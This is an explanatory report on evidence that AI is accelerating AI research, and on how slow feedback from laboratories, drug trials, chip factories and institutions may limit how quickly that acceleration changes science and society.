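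Newer evidence is mixed. In a November test called FrontierML, five models had 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning research problems, and all five fell short of the test's target (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). That same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

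### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can do a whole project alone. METR, a testing organisation, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

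The public evidence for the doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, which AI handles best. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

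The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They derived the 1.7 figure from METR's estimate, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

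Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' thinking must have increased if AI progress has doubled in speed. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If thinking and experiment compute matter equally and ρ is 0, thinking must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses about ten times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

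These numbers give little indication of where the ceiling is. With compute fixed and equal weights, twelve times as much thinking would make software progress 3.5 times as fast at ρ = 0, 3.0 times at −0.2, 2.4 times at −0.5 and 1.8 times at −1. The estimates are too rough to rule out any of the four. The curves separate clearly only at higher levels of thinking, so the company could be getting a real speed-up today and still have a low ceiling that it hasn't reached.

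Compute probably wasn't fixed either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both would make it 4 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for this extra compute, AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, much of the apparent gain from faster thinking came from running more experiments.

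The speed-up is consistent with the failures in the research tests. At Anthropic, people can still choose the questions, notice when a result looks wrong and abandon a bad direction, while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Human judgement may be compensating for the weakness that both Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress to continue on goals that a computer can check, such as making models cheaper to run, but doubt that it will spread to AI research as a whole.

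METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR ruled out compute for experiments as a bottleneck.

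## How far would slow feedback from the world hold back fast AI?

An AI company can test many ideas on its own chips in hours or days. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and a government may not find out whether a policy worked until after the next election. If AI research accelerates, waits like these will help determine how soon the rest of the world changes.

Mathematicians don't have to wait for feedback from the world, because the axioms determine the answer and a computer can check a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100, including the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

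Progress looks different in fields that need laboratories. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to an interview with one of the study's leaders (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble, 2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up computational work, physical experiments and checking become the bottleneck.

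The mathematical results are strong evidence that a better reasoner can get far more out of fixed evidence. They are weaker evidence about the value of reasoning for longer. Binder estimates that the successful attempts on nine of the solved problems used only about $110 of computing each on average, although the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took about $2.7 million. The solved problems may also have been the ones that suited the models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them in October. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the others the models would have solved with more thinking time.

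Even in mathematics, checking a solution can cost more than finding it. Binder estimates that putting a proof into a form that a computer could check cost about $940 on average. But that work can be done with more computing, whereas a biologist often has to wait for results.

The survey is weaker evidence, because it relies on scientists' impressions and has no comparison group. Discovery can also speed up while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one idea in ten is right. If AI doubles the supply of ideas to 20 a month, the backlog grows by ten a month. A laboratory that picks ideas at random still averages one discovery a month, but one that can pick out the best ideas makes two. AI may not yet help much with picking. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Evans (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses that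 language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and found that the models seldom reject weak ideas. Some of the backlog may therefore be ideas that aren't worth testing.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines records of 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and rise at most 15 to 16 times if AI did every non-physical step. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. Both fields need little laboratory work, so the limit in biology would presumably be lower.

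### What limits the value of intelligence?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which is little use if the air force has run out of planes. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still hold them back.

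| Limit | Amodei's example | Could intelligence loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Partly, if tests on cells could replace tests on live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Partly, by getting a larger particle accelerator built sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hardly at all |
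| People and rules | Drug trials must meet legal requirements | Partly, by improving the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI a great deal at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around some of them. He guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could bring a century's worth in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

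He expects so much partly because he thinks scientists could have made many great discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinkers might have noticed earlier, but researchers also used some of those years to gather evidence. They sequenced many more bacterial genomes, and in 2007 they showed by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. The important clue is also easier to recognise afterwards than to pick out from thousands of other oddities in bacterial DNA.

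Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and others who share much of his outlook expect slower progress. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that human failings, institutions and laws will hold back progress more than he thinks.

### A drug from first idea to approval

Medicine involves nearly all of these limits. Suppose that a new cancer drug takes ten years to reach patients, divided as follows.

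| Stage | Months | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 24 | Thinking |
| Tests on cells and animals | 18 | Biology |
| Planning trials and analysing results | 12 | Thinking |
| Ethics reviews, hospital contracts and the regulator's decision | 17 | Rules and organisations |
| Small trials of safety and dose | 18 | Biology |
| Main trial | 31 | Biology and recruitment |

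If thinking took no time at all, the drug would still take 84 months, so development would be only 1.4 times as fast.

But better thinking might also produce a better drug, which would be quicker to test. Suppose median survival is 12 months without the drug and 15 months with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers must wait until about 630 patients have died. If they recruit 40 patients a month, the trial takes about 31 months. If the drug doubled median survival to 24 months, they would need only about 65 deaths, and the trial would take about 9 months. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure their benefits.

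Running more of the trial in parallel also helps, though less than one might expect. If the researchers recruited ten times as many patients a month, the weaker drug's trial would still take about 8 months and need more than 3,300 patients. Recruiting more patients doesn't make each patient's illness progress faster, and researchers would still need five years to observe a side effect that appears after five years.

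The COVID-19 vaccines show how much the delays caused by rules and organisations can shrink. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing, manufacture and review then took most of the rest of the year. Amodei says such vaccines took nine months to approve and thinks two would have been enough. However, governments spent heavily to save time, and the trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease.

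A good enough computer model of the body could shorten the biological stages too. Suppose it cut the cell and animal tests to 3 months and the small trials to 9, while reforms cut reviews and contracts to 5. With instant thinking and the stronger drug, development would take 26 months instead of 120. But researchers would need measurements to build the model, and would have to check its predictions against results in real patients before regulators could rely on it. The first drugs would probably still go through most of the slow tests.

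AI could also increase the number of new drugs each year without developing any single drug faster. With enough laboratories and volunteers, it could develop a hundred drugs at once. After the first wait of several years, new treatments would arrive far more often than they do today. Amodei's forecast relies on this parallel work as well as on faster trials.

### Chips and factories

AI progress itself may come to depend on slow industries. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could help build better AI. For each loop, the last column of the table gives how likely they think it is that progress would keep accelerating if AI drove that loop and the ones above it.

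| Feedback loop | What AI would improve | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

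The software loop can repeat fastest. Four three-month training runs fit into a year, and if each doubled AI's ability to do research, that ability would grow sixteenfold. A chip factory might take more than a year to build. Chip technology falls in between. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, factories would need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist.

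The slower loops may be more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials don't run short. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. The evidence for software is less clear. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Anything above 1 means acceleration. Their percentages also leave out regulation and conflict.

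If a shortage of compute for experiments prevents an explosion driven by software alone, as the previous section suggested it might, AI could still accelerate later through more and better chips. The takeoff would then depend on how quickly people and robots could build factories. That would give the public more warning, since new factories are much harder to hide than a new training method.

### Does ability itself need practice in the world?

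Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the stronger claim that slow feedback would limit how capable AI becomes as well as what it can achieve. On this view, AI that automated AI research inside a data centre would become superb at research and programming but would not learn to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease. Reed's reason is that getting good at most tasks takes practice, and most tasks can only be practised slowly, in the real world.

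The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. An isolated AI could judge its successors only by tests, and might raise their scores without making them more useful. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

Reed also doesn't think that learning more from each example would solve the problem, because many tasks have no useful examples. Biographies describe how presidents won elections, but they don't record the thousands of small decisions involved. Models can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Simulation fails for a similar reason, since a company can't simulate what customers will think of a new product if the customers won't know until they see it.

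In the essay on data bottlenecks described in the previous section, Forethought agrees that a model trained on one task often does badly at another, but argues that methods of learning transfer well. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by the same method. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore develop a system that learns any job from as few examples as a person needs, and then collect the examples quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of each job.

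But all 300 years would come from the same four months. The recordings would show thousands of sales calls from start to finish, but not how a four-year drug trial ended or how a company survived a recession. For jobs where results come quickly, recording many people at once is a good substitute for long experience. A strategist or an investor may need to see how decisions turn out years later, and old records would supply only some of that information. Forethought also acknowledges that companies may refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage.

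Reed admits that part of the argument is a guess. In one example, Reed spends weeks planning a strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, and the strategy fails within minutes. This is a fair warning about plans made in isolation, but someone who had mastered many other strategy games would probably lose less badly and learn more from the defeat. Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about how far AI's skills would transfer in this way.

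### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. Even an AI that could do a doctor's job would have to wait for hospitals, insurers and courts to decide how to use it. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and link to Amodei's essay as an example of that view.

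The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Amodei also lists people and rules among the limits, and Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, gives the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while trials still take years. The useful question is therefore whether anyone can redesign the trials.

History gives some support to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the motors.

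AI could shorten that delay by helping with the reorganisation, which electric motors could not do. New companies can design their work around AI from the start, and competition can force older ones to follow. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The guess is less plausible for courts, public hospitals and planning offices, because few competitors can replace them. Software companies might therefore change within months, while permits for a new power station take as long as they do now.

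### Ways round the wait

AI can sometimes practise in a simulation. Engineers already train robots this way, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, and it works when they know the physics well enough. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what its builders know or assume, so it can't supply a missing fact about a disease or an enemy's intentions. It can also mislead, like the machine-learned weather models that fail to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors.

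AI can also learn from existing data. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results on a scale no person could match, and use what it learns to improve the next experiment. Old results may hold many overlooked clues like CRISPR. But once AI has found them, further progress will depend more on new experiments.

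The most important reply may be that an agent can act well without predicting well. Suppose a government will fall if any one of three wavering members votes against it, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so. The government then has a 34% chance of surviving. If the prime minister offers all three a concession that cuts each one's chance of rebelling to 5%, the government's chance rises to 86%, even though nobody has found out who would have rebelled. The prime minister still has to know which concession would work, and Reed would say that politicians learn this only by practising politics.

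*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI could sometimes take its ten best guesses about how something works and build a device that works in all ten cases. Its example is navigation satellites that carried two clocks, one with Einstein's corrections and one without. On a test satellite launched in 1977, engineers left the correction switched off for about 20 days, measured how far the clock drifted, and then turned it on. Because they had prepared for both possibilities, they didn't have to build another satellite, but they still used a measurement to choose between the two settings.

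This approach works best when options are easy to combine and mistakes are easy to reverse. An army can't send the same soldiers to ten places at once, and a country that starts a war on a wrong guess can't undo the decision.

### What would count as evidence?

Several developments over the next few years could show how strongly slow feedback holds AI back.

| What to watch | Sign that it holds AI back little | Sign that it holds AI back a lot |
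|---|---|---|
| Drugs designed by AI | Far more succeed in human trials, and larger benefits make the trials shorter | Success rates barely change and more drugs queue for trials |
| Laboratory science | Confirmed discoveries rise along with the backlog | Only the backlog rises |
| AI development | Software progress keeps accelerating while the supply of chips grows slowly | Progress speeds up only when more chips arrive |
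| Unfamiliar jobs | AI learns a job from about as many examples as a person needs | Each job needs its own large collection of data |
| Companies using AI | Productivity rises soon after each new model | Productivity rises years later, mainly in companies that have reorganised |

The evidence on drugs will come slowly because trials take years. Researchers could test AI on unfamiliar jobs much sooner by putting it in full charge of some small businesses and comparing it with new human managers who had the same budget and number of months to practice. If the AI did badly even with complete freedom, that would support Reed's claim that it needs more contact with the world. If it did well but established companies still took years to benefit from the same model, that would support Kapoor and colleagues.
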